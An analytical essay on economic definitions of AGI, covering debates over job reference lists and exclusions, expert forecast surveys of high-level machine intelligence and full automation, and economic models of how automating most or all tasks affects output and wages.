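Julian Togelius, a computer scientist, thinks that the effect of automation on the value of work is a reason to reject economic definitions of AGI altogether. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues roughly as follows:

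1. Suppose a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. That work then loses much of its economic value, and people mostly stop doing it.
3. People find new valuable work, as they have after earlier waves of automation.
4. It seems preposterous to claim that the technology would also be better than people at work they came up with in response to it.

If he is right, a machine can outperform people at most of the valuable work on an old reference list, but never for long at most of the valuable work people do now. He imagines telling someone a thousand years ago that few people would farm and many would be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. The listener could hardly have put those jobs on a reference list.

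The second step is partly right. When machines make something cheaply, its price usually falls, and so does the share of spending that goes to it. But the product still matters, as food does even though growing it now takes a much smaller share of the labor force. Weights based on market prices are therefore unstable, which matters a lot for a measure based on wages and much less for one based on a fixed list of occupations.

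The fourth step is the weakest. A combine harvester can't learn another job, so people who left the fields could move into work that harvesters couldn't do. But many people use "AGI" to mean a machine that learns new jobs as readily as people do. If a new job appeared in 2040, such a machine could train for it alongside the first human applicants. Togelius may be right that no such machine will exist, but the history of machines that couldn't learn jobs isn't strong evidence for this.

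People could also find new work without being better at it than machines. An employer might hire a person because the machine costs more, or because customers prefer a person. So the fourth step could be false even if the third is true.

Togelius is more convincing when he says the economic definition is "relative to a particular time and culture". He imagines taking a language model, a computer and a large battery back to the distant past. The model could give advice about farming, but it couldn't sow fields, milk cows or build a boat, and most people did work of that kind. The same system might therefore cover a large share of the work in a modern office economy but very little in an ancient one. A reference list needs to specify a place as well as a date, because the mix of jobs also differs between countries at the same date.

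He goes further and concludes that AGI is a useless and even misleading concept. But depending on time and place doesn't by itself make a concept useless or misleading. The poverty rate depends on both too, and people can use it as long as they know which country and year it refers to. "More than 90% of US jobs in 2025" is a definite standard, though someone may reasonably doubt that it captures general intelligence.

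### A fixed list or an updated one

Fixing the list of jobs at a stated date, as Aguilera Briones does, makes results comparable over time. If a system can do 60% of 2025 jobs one year and 70% the next, with the same weights and standard, the rise reflects a change in the system.

But a fixed list goes out of date. By 2045, some jobs on a 2025 list may no longer exist, and many people may have jobs that aren't on it. Even an occupation that keeps its name can change so much that a system able to do the 2025 version would fail at the 2045 version. Someone relying on the old list could conclude that machines can do 95% of jobs when they can do a much smaller share of the jobs people have by then. The farming example is an extreme case of this mistake.

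Updating the list solves that problem but creates a worse one if the weights come from human employment. In the ten-occupation economy, the system initially covers 30% of workers. Once the 30 office workers have moved to manual jobs, nobody works in the six office occupations, so an updated list gives those occupations no weight. If the system can't do manual work, its coverage falls to zero because it has replaced every office worker.

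An updated list could therefore hide automation. If people always moved to whatever machines couldn't yet do, coverage might stay low forever while the number of occupations machines had taken over kept growing. ParrotRobot's version avoids this by including the work AI does in the total. A worker-weighted measure would then require estimating how many people would have done the machine's work, which becomes harder as the economy changes. If a machine produces a million legal letters because they cost almost nothing, counting all the lawyers needed to write them by hand would be misleading.

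People who measure inflation have a similar problem with the basket of goods, which Mann used as a comparison for his test. An old basket includes things people no longer buy, but a new one makes it harder to compare prices over time. They can update the basket periodically and calculate results for both baskets in the year of the change. Similarly, an examiner could test a system in 2030 against both the 2025 and 2030 job lists, so that a drop in coverage caused by the new list wouldn't be mistaken for a decline in the system.

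For AGI, a separate figure for new jobs would be more useful still. In 2040, an examiner could report that a system can do 92% of jobs on the 2025 list, weighted by 2025 employment, and can learn 40% of the occupations that have appeared since. The first number measures how much of the old economy the system could take over. The second tests Togelius's claim that people will keep inventing work that machines can't do, and a score of 92% on both would be strong evidence against that claim.

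## Which jobs may be left out, and how that moves the forecasts

Someone still has to decide which jobs belong on a reference list, even if the list is fixed at a stated date. If it includes serving on a jury, no machine can do every job until courts accept machines as jurors, however well it might weigh the evidence. A supporter of the all-jobs threshold can avoid this problem by requiring only "all viable jobs", meaning those a machine could in principle hold.

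The phrase "all viable jobs" has no settled meaning and is easy to abuse. If a job counts as viable only when a system can do it, then every system, even a pocket calculator, can do all viable jobs. Excluding a job is fair only if someone could give the reason before finding out whether any machine can do it.

### Physical jobs

Several published definitions, including METR's, leave out physical work. A program without a body can still be intelligent, which is the usual reason for leaving it out, but physical jobs also take a lot of learning. A roofing robot with hands as good as a person's might keep dropping shingles because its software never learns to adjust its grip in the wind. That failure to learn would not count against it under a definition that leaves out all physical jobs.

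Excluding physical jobs leaves out a lot of work. Home health and personal care is one of the three largest occupations in the US, and it includes bathing and dressing patients. A system that can do every non-physical job is therefore well short of doing every job. With this exclusion, the all-jobs threshold covers only some jobs, though it may be the right threshold for someone who mainly wants to know about office work.

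Definitions that leave out only *mainly* physical jobs need a threshold for how much physical work makes a job mainly physical. A surgeon might operate for 15 hours a week and spend 30 on consultations and notes. By hours, that job is mainly non-physical, so it isn't left out, and a system has to be able to do the operations too.

### Jobs people want a human to do

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services for which "the fact that a human was in the loop" is part of the value. Patel's examples were a ballerina and a barista, since many people who go to a performance or a café want a person there.

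An informal forum article, *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation*, predicts that some jobs reserved for humans will survive even after AI can outperform people at all cognitive and physical labor. If that is right, a system that does all this labor better than people could still miss an all-jobs threshold with no exclusions. This is a good reason to make some allowance for human-reserved jobs.

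One way to find out why a machine fails at such a job is to hide that it is a machine. Orchestras often hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges hear only the playing. If the judges reject a machine behind the screen, it probably lacks the ability, but if it wins and the audience walks out on learning what it is, it failed for some other reason. A robot ballet dancer can't be hidden this way, but we can still ask whether people would object to the same performance from a human.

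Removing the whole job from the list goes further than necessary. A priest visits the sick, writes sermons, looks after a parish budget and celebrates sacraments. Many believers would consider a sacrament from a machine invalid, so it would be fairer to leave out the sacraments and still test the machine on the other tasks, such as writing coherent sermons and keeping track of the budget.

In a few jobs, little remains to test. A counselor who has recovered from addiction may help her clients mainly because she has been through it herself. A machine can't have that history, however skilled it is, so leaving out the whole job seems reasonable. But if the examiner removed every job in which some customers prefer a person, the list could shrink a great deal, and nobody knows by how much. Imas complains that economists lack good data on what consumers would want. Tastes also change, as they did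 when passengers stopped expecting a person to operate the elevator.

### Jobs the law reserves for people

A legal ban on machines, like the marriage counselor's license, isn't evidence that they would do the job badly. Legislators sometimes have a reason that does concern ability, such as a record of dangerous mistakes, but then the evidence is the mistakes, which a trial of the machines would also reveal.

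If legally reserved jobs were removed from the list, a system could become AGI through a change in the law, without any improvement in its abilities. Suppose a system can do 1,400 of 1,500 jobs, and the legislature then bans machines from the other 100. The system can do every job that remains on the list, so it now counts as AGI. The same system could also count as AGI in one country but not in another with different laws.

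It is better to keep a job on the list even if the law bars AI from doing it, so that the law doesn't affect the list's length. For example, researchers could have a system hear the evidence in a mock trial and discuss it with volunteer jurors, then compare its reasoning with theirs.

### Jobs a machine can do only at a higher cost

A machine that keeps accurate books for $200 an hour can do bookkeeping, even if no business would pay that much. Someone interested in intelligence should count it as a job the machine can do, but someone interested in unemployment should not, because bookkeepers' jobs are safe until the price falls. Neither has a reason to leave bookkeeping off the list of jobs to consider.

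A very high cost can indicate weak ability, though. A system might write 10,000 versions of each set of accounts and use an expensive checking program to find the right one. A cost limit, perhaps ten times the human wage, would rule out such brute force while still passing a capable system that costs more than a human worker.

Requiring machines to be cheaper than people is much stricter, and whether a machine meets that requirement depends on local wages. A machine that costs $25 an hour would be cheaper than most American lawyers but more expensive than a bookkeeper in a poor country.

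"All viable jobs" can be a principled standard if the examiner ignores only the parts of each job that depend on being human or having legal permission. Nearly every job then stays on the list, so the standard is still close to an all-jobs threshold. If the examiner instead removes whole jobs, the standard becomes a partial threshold and may exclude a large share of jobs.

### Two questions about nearly the same thing

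The best-known surveys of AI researchers already use a rule of this kind. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run them since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022.

The survey in "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" had two questions about human-level performance. One, answered by 1,714 people, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, answered by 774 people, was about full automation of labor, which arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

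Respondents to both questions were told to ignore any aspects of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and the example given was being accepted as a juror. They were also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both questions included physical work, and machines had to be both better and cheaper than people.

The forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two events should be close together. If machines could do every task in bookkeeping better and more cheaply than people, little of the bookkeeper's job would be left. The definition of full automation even refers to an occupation as a "task". Because different people answered the two questions, the gap doesn't mean any one researcher gave contradictory answers.

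The gap also appears in the 2016 and 2024 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey's dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

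| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for full automation moved 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. A date that can change that much in a year isn't a very stable guide to what researchers expect, so it would be a mistake to read much into the exact gap between the two.

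### Why the answers are so far apart

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though they suggest several possibilities. Portfolio reports that the latest survey didn't settle the question either.

One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a world war might therefore have given later dates for full automation. But this would explain most of the 69-year gap between the two forecasts only if they thought a disruption lasting decades was quite likely.

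Another explanation is that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey contains some evidence against this. Before answering the question on full automation, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Computer and mathematical work received the most answers, with 91, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Management and the arts came next. Some healthcare jobs, such as surgery, require skilled use of the hands, but none of the five largest groups consists mainly of manual labor. Many of these AI researchers apparently thought that jobs like their own would be among the last to be automated.

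The arts group, which also includes sports and media, had 39 answers. A public preference for human performers seems most relevant to this group, and respondents may have found it hard to ignore despite the instructions. But most of the answers in the top five groups were for other kinds of work.

Respondents may also have forecast adoption, contrary to the instructions. The economist Jakub Growiec suggested in a forum comment that full automation should come only slightly later than HLMI, because of costs. But both definitions already require machines to be cheaper than workers, so the cost of running them can't explain much of the gap.

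The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before answering the question on full automation, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then thought of an especially difficult occupation. Someone who has just decided that mathematicians will be among the last to be automated may give a date for mathematicians when asked about all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" may just picture a very capable machine. If so, respondents may have given full automation a later date because they took the word "all" more seriously, or because a vivid example made them too pessimistic. The survey can't show which reason is right, but AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by giving some people the list of occupations before the HLMI question.

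The method of combining answers may then have exaggerated the difference. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, so it isn't the median answer, although Sarma and colleagues call it a median.

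When opinion is divided, a few changed answers can greatly shift the date that an average of this kind produces. Suppose 45 of 100 researchers are certain that an event will happen in 2050, and the other 55 are certain of 2150. The average probability stays at 45% for a century, so the published 50% date is 2150. If six of the 55 switched to 2050, the published date would be 2050. Real answers are much less extreme, but in the 2023 survey the two questions were only ten years apart at the 10% level (2027 and 2037), compared with 69 years at the 50% level. Adamczewski (2024) also points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment.

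The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

### Does strict wording put AGI out of reach?

The surveys give limited support to skeptics of the all-jobs threshold, who argue that requiring AGI to do every job could postpone it almost indefinitely. Researchers in the latest survey expected full automation to be more than 70 years away. But a definition that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people produced a forecast of 2042, so researchers evidently don't think such a definition makes AGI unreachable.

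These forecasts also come from only some AI experts. AI Impacts emailed the latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less in the venues that supplied the names. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

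A more serious limitation is that the survey didn't ask about 90% or 95% of jobs, so it can't show how many years the last few jobs add. Comments on the 2023 results by two outside researchers suggest why this matters, since someone could agree with both. In Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology*, Chris McComb of Carnegie Mellon University said it was "extremely" unlikely that machines would be able to do all occupations by 2037, because AI often struggles in unfamiliar situations. That isn't far from the survey's own figure of 10%. Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was also skeptical of the timeline, but he had no doubt that AI could do the vast majority of present jobs in technologically advanced economies by 2050.

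*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its panel consisted of AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey's definition of AGI leaves out mainly physical jobs but requires the system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every other occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

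If there is an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhat later. Multiplying medians from two questions is a rough method, but reporting 2050 without mentioning that it assumes agreement by 2100 makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

The institute's date is 48 years earlier than the latest one for full automation. Leaving out physical jobs may explain part of that gap, but not necessarily much of it, because HLMI includes physical work and still has an earlier date than the institute's AGI. HLMI's earlier date might be due to the institute's high standard of performance, the requirement that panelists agree, or differences in who answered.

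Attributing a difference between two surveys to their definitions is generally risky. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "most human professions", which sounds much easier than doing every task. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that others specialized in general intelligence and might have been inclined to expect it early. A better test would ask the same people about several definitions, as one reader suggested in the forum discussion.

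### A forecast of less than 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most pessimistic figure for a demanding definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". They took this to mean that such systems must already be in large-scale use by 2043. Neither self-driving vehicles that could replace every human driver nor language models that read and write as well as people would be enough.

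They divided the path to this goal into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Five of the steps are about avoiding delays.

| Step | Estimate | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | Needed for AGI under almost any definition |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Partly the contest's requirement of quick training |
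| Get running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | The contest's requirement of human cost or less |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% | "Nearly all" tasks includes physical ones |
| Greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | Their reading that AGI must be in wide use |
| Avoid delay from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depression | 38% (70% × 90% × 70% × 90% × 95%) | A delay could push AGI past 2043 |

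Multiplying all ten estimates gives 0.4%. Leaving out the robots raises this to about 0.7%, leaving out the expansion of chips and power as well raises it to 1.4%, and also leaving out the limit on running costs raises it to 9%. This breakdown is rough, because each estimate assumes the earlier steps and would change without them. But it suggests that requiring physical work, wide use and low cost lowers the forecast by a factor of about 23. The 9% is the combined chance that the other seven steps, on algorithms, learning and delays, all succeed.

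The definition is why low cost is on the list, but the estimate of only 16% comes from assumptions about hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. Even with that improvement, computers would still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, so an AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed far less computation than a brain. They considered this possible but unlikely.

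Under the same definition, the total would rise to about 15% if learning speed, cost, robots and production each had a 90% chance and the other estimates stayed the same. The contest's judges, who wrote the definition, put the chance of AGI by 2043 between roughly 10% and 45%. They may not have meant to require wide use, but that can't explain the whole difference from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose estimates still multiply to only 2.3% when the expansion of production and all five possible delays are left out.

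Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They also think AGI is likely to arrive eventually, and considerably more likely to arrive after 2043 than before.

This forecast is poor evidence that a requirement to do every job puts AGI out of reach. The contest's definition required nearly all valuable tasks, so a system could have met it without being able to do the last few jobs, and none of the ten steps concerns those jobs. The low figure comes from doubts that AI could do ordinary work cheaply, with capable robots and on a large scale, within twenty years.

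## Whether the last few jobs matter to the economy

A system that can do 90% of jobs might change the economy almost as much as one that can do them all. If so, the date that matters for output and wages is when AI reaches a partial threshold. But the missing 10% might instead hold back the rest of the economy, which would give supporters of the all-jobs threshold an economic argument to add to their argument about learning. Economists have modeled economies close to full automation, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about the remaining work.

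### When most tasks become free

A restaurant needs both cooking and dishwashing. If a machine made dishwashing free, the restaurant might wash a few more dishes, but it would still need just as much cooking to serve the same number of dinners. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.5, if dishwashing becomes 10% cheaper relative to cooking, restaurants use only about 5% more of it relative to cooking. At zero, they always use the two in the same proportion, like left and right shoes. Above 1, they switch so readily to an input that becomes relatively cheaper that its share of the budget grows.

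A simple model shows why this number matters. Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks, each of which starts with the same amount of labor, and treat each job as one task. Let yᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done, as a multiple of its starting level. With an elasticity of σ, output is

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so this becomes

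Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/yᵢ)

At the start every yᵢ is 1, so output is 1. Now machines make a share s of the tasks free. The economy can have as much of those tasks as it wants, so 1/yᵢ falls to zero for each of them. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, which are a share 1 − s of the total. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor as before, so its 1/yᵢ is 1 − s. The average is then

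s × 0 + (1 − s) × (1 − s) = (1 − s)²

and output is (1 − s)^−2. At 50% automation, output is 4 times its starting level. It doubles because half the tasks no longer take any labor, and doubles again because the other half get twice as many workers. At 90% it is 100 times its starting level, and at 100% it has no limit.

For any elasticity σ between 0 and 1, the same steps give (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives the same expression for wages when machines are unlimited.

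| Share of tasks automated | Output at elasticity 0.2 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 18 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 95% | 42 times | 400 times | 3.2 million times |
| 99% | 316 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The 100-fold rise in output from 90% automation would be an enormous change, since it would take more than 230 years at 2% annual growth. But at an elasticity of 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by another 100, so 90% automation is far from equivalent to full automation in this model.

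Automating the last task also greatly changes wages. Because the automated tasks cost nothing, all income goes to the people doing the remaining ones, and at 90% automation their average pay is 100 times what it was. Once machines can do the last task for free, nobody needs to pay workers.

The ceiling on output can be quite low if the work left to humans is a large category. If machines did everything except physical work, and physical work made up half of all tasks, output could at most quadruple. If the definition of AGI leaves out physical jobs, an economy could therefore have AGI and still face a fairly tight limit on its growth.

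With an elasticity above 1, the remaining jobs no longer cap output. Suppose machines do only 10% of tasks but make each of those a million times as abundant. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by just 23%, because the other 90% of tasks still contribute almost as much to the average of 1/yᵢ as before. At an elasticity of 2, output rises about 10,000-fold, because the exponent on each yᵢ is positive and the average keeps growing as the mach, tasks become more abundant. People replace most of what human workers produce with things machines make. The workers' pay rises about 96-fold but comes to less than 1% of all income. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output also has no ceiling, but it grows slowly, rising only about 4.4-fold in this example.

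The model gives absurd results if piano tuning is the only one of 1,500 equally important jobs that machines can't do. The entire workforce would become piano tuners, and output would stop growing at 2.25 million times its starting level because it was limited by the amount of tuning. In reality, people would accept badly tuned pianos. The model goes wrong here because it treats every task as equally essential.

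### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) and divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if, for output to grow without limit, either the amount of that work must also grow without limit or an extra unit of it must become infinitely valuable. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds.

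Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. He says these examples are only illustrative, because the boundary depends on what people want in the future and what alternatives they have. Judges might be bottleneck work instead, since a much larger economy would presumably have many more contract disputes, and companies might be reluctant to invest if they had to wait decades for a ruling.

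This differs slightly from asking whether an elasticity is below 1. In the example with an elasticity of 2, output had no ceiling, but the value of human work kept rising with output. Restrepo would still class that work as a bottleneck, because its price would rise forever.

He defines AGI as machines that can do every kind of work people now do, including physical work, given enough compute (computing power). He includes therapy, arguing that a machine could make up for its lack of a human touch by using far more computation to help the patient. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

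Under those assumptions, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo reasons that if people kept one essential kind of work to themselves, the machines' part of the economy would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size. Additional machine output would be worth less and less, so moving some compute into the human part would create more value.

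Output then grows at the same rate as compute. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, extra compute is of limited use without people to work with it. In this formula, people and computers simply add to each other's output.

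Each worker earns the value of the compute they save. If H and Q are both 100, workers get half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, output is 50 times as large and total wages are unchanged, but workers get only 1% of income. As compute keeps growing, labor's share approaches zero.

Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they wouldn't accept less outside it. The argument fails if other resources are also scarce, since the people in the zone would have to compete for land and energy with an economy full of machines. Restrepo thinks this is a limited worry, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

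If only supplementary work stays human, growth doesn't slow down. Potters, waiters and live performers may keep their jobs indefinitely, because the compute needed to replace them is more valuable elsewhere. But their pay doesn't keep up with the economy. If the compute to do a potter's work costs $30,000 a year, a potter can't earn more than that for long, because someone would use the compute instead. Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed" if people stopped working in such an economy.

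A system that couldn't do these jobs at all is a slightly different case, since Restrepo assumes that machines could do them and that they are left to humans because it is cheaper. His result on growth should still hold if the economy can keep growing while the amount of all the missing work stays fixed. His limit on wages might not hold, because it depends on employers being able to use a machine instead. Potters' wages would then depend on how much an increasingly rich society would pay for pots.

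Because of the division between essential and supplementary jobs, a system that can do fewer jobs can raise output more. Suppose there are 100 equally large jobs, of which 95 are essential to one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and five are supplementary. One system can do all 95 essential jobs and none of the others. A second can do every job except one essential one. If automated work is free, output can grow without limit with the first system but stops at roughly 9,000 times its starting level with the second. Yet only the second system meets a 98% threshold for job coverage.

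Admittedly, a ceiling of 9,000 would hardly worry anyone now alive, but essential work that AI can't do would matter sooner if it made up a larger share of the economy. That work might also be scattered across many jobs, and so hard to see in a list of occupations. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that growth will be limited by people's capacity to verify what AI has done. If they are right, the bottleneck is part of the work of accountants, engineers and doctors, rather than a single profession that machines can't enter.

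Restrepo's results describe a distant limit. He estimates that all today's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computers' total capacity. Unless machines need much less computation than brains do, labor's share of income could stay large for a long time after AGI exists.

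The last few jobs could pay very well before they are automated. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If compute is scarce, firms automate each kind of work gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate some jobs, people in those jobs may earn large premiums, which disappear suddenly when someone works out how. An electrician might earn a high income in the last year before robots can do the work well, but couldn't count on that income to repay a long mortgage.

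### When labor stops being scarce

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, economists at the University of Virginia, drop a different assumption, that automated work is free. In their model, machines are a form of capital, and their supply is limited.

Korinek and Suh divide all human work into tiny tasks that never change, so new jobs are just new combinations of old tasks. The tasks differ in complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time, and AGI arrives when they can do all of them. In the tasks machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labor. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, and markets are competitive. In the basic version, all workers are alike and can move to any task.

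As machines take over more tasks, the available capital has to cover more work, while workers crowd into what is left. If there are K units of capital and L units of labor, Korinek and Suh show that labor stops being scarce when the automated share reaches

K ÷ (K + L)

Automating more tasks stops making the economy more productive once each remaining task has as much labor as each automated task has capital. Beyond that point, the extra workers can do no better than work alongside the machines at the same rate of pay. This threshold is 50% of tasks when there are equal amounts of capital and labor, and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labor. It doesn't depend on the elasticity.

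Their formulas give the following results for an elasticity of 0.5, one unit of labor and a fixed ten units of capital. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 10.99 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Here 90% coverage has practically the same effect as 100%. Output is within 0.1% of its maximum, and wages, which begin to fall at around 70% coverage, have already lost nearly all their gains. In a lecture published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek likewise expects that wages will probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse suddenly.

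In the first model, the last 10% of tasks looked vital because machines were unlimited. With a fixed stock of machines, the economy runs out of capital before it runs out of tasks to automate. Over time, people can save and build more machines, which raises the share of tasks that can be automated before capital runs out and makes human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or saving goes faster.

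Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. They start with machines doing 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor, which puts the initial threshold at 82%.

- In "business as usual", machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise with it.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, while growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
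- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In a "bout of automation", machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but leave a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first. Around the ninth year, there is enough capital to make human labor scarce again, and wages recover.

In the last two scenarios, wages collapse at a similar stage, so the tasks that machines can't yet do give workers little protection at first. These tasks matter more later, because wages recover only if some work still needs people. If the economy's stock of machines could adjust instantly, wages would keep rising until automation reached 100%, then collapse.

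Wages may not keep rising even if there is always work that only people can do. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages rise forever if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, wages collapse and stay low. Adding a fixed resource to the model, such as land or minerals, makes the outcome worse for workers. People eventually stop building up capital, and labor stops being scarce however long the tail of human tasks.

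Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", tasks that society chooses to keep for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything. Wages would then depend more on how much work people kept for themselves than on whether machines had mastered the last job.

The assumption that any worker can move to any task is the least realistic one here, and it probably makes the period before the collapse look better for workers than it would be. A bookkeeper who loses her job can't quickly become a surgeon. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of stars can earn more and more while automation devalues most other workers' labor. The average wage could therefore stay high even after most people's pay had fallen.

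### Working together

Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, his colleague Andrew Koh, and Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, think economists should look at whole organizations. Their October 2026 essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), emphasizes coordination between AI agents and criticizes tests that examine one agent alone. The technical paper behind it, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), uses a model of a small economy to show why.

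It has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, so the elasticity of substitution between coding and writing is 0.5. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, because the low writing skill pulls the mean down. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

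An AI with a skill of 4 in both would have a competence of 4, more than twice that of anyone in this economy working alone, but a mixed team would still outperform it. A system could therefore be better than the average worker without putting human firms out of business, though that would also depend on the system's cost.

The other part of the model is how well the members of a firm work together, which Imas and colleagues score as c. While c is below 1, a firm has a best size:

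best number of workers = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

A typical coder or writer has a c of 0.75, so the best size is six. If c were 0.95, the best size would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Once c passes 1, there is no best size, and every extra worker makes the rest more productive. People can't raise c above 1, according to Imas and colleagues, because their attention is limited, they lose information when they hand over work, and they have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI might avoid these problems by sharing everything they know and working toward the same goal.

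Imas and colleagues use these two scores to define four stages:

| Stage | Skill at tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least matches the average person working alone, but doesn't beat the best person at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Beats everyone at every task | No higher than 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | Doesn't beat the best person at every task | Above 1 |
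| Artificial superintelligence | Beats everyone at every task | Above 1, and better than any person |

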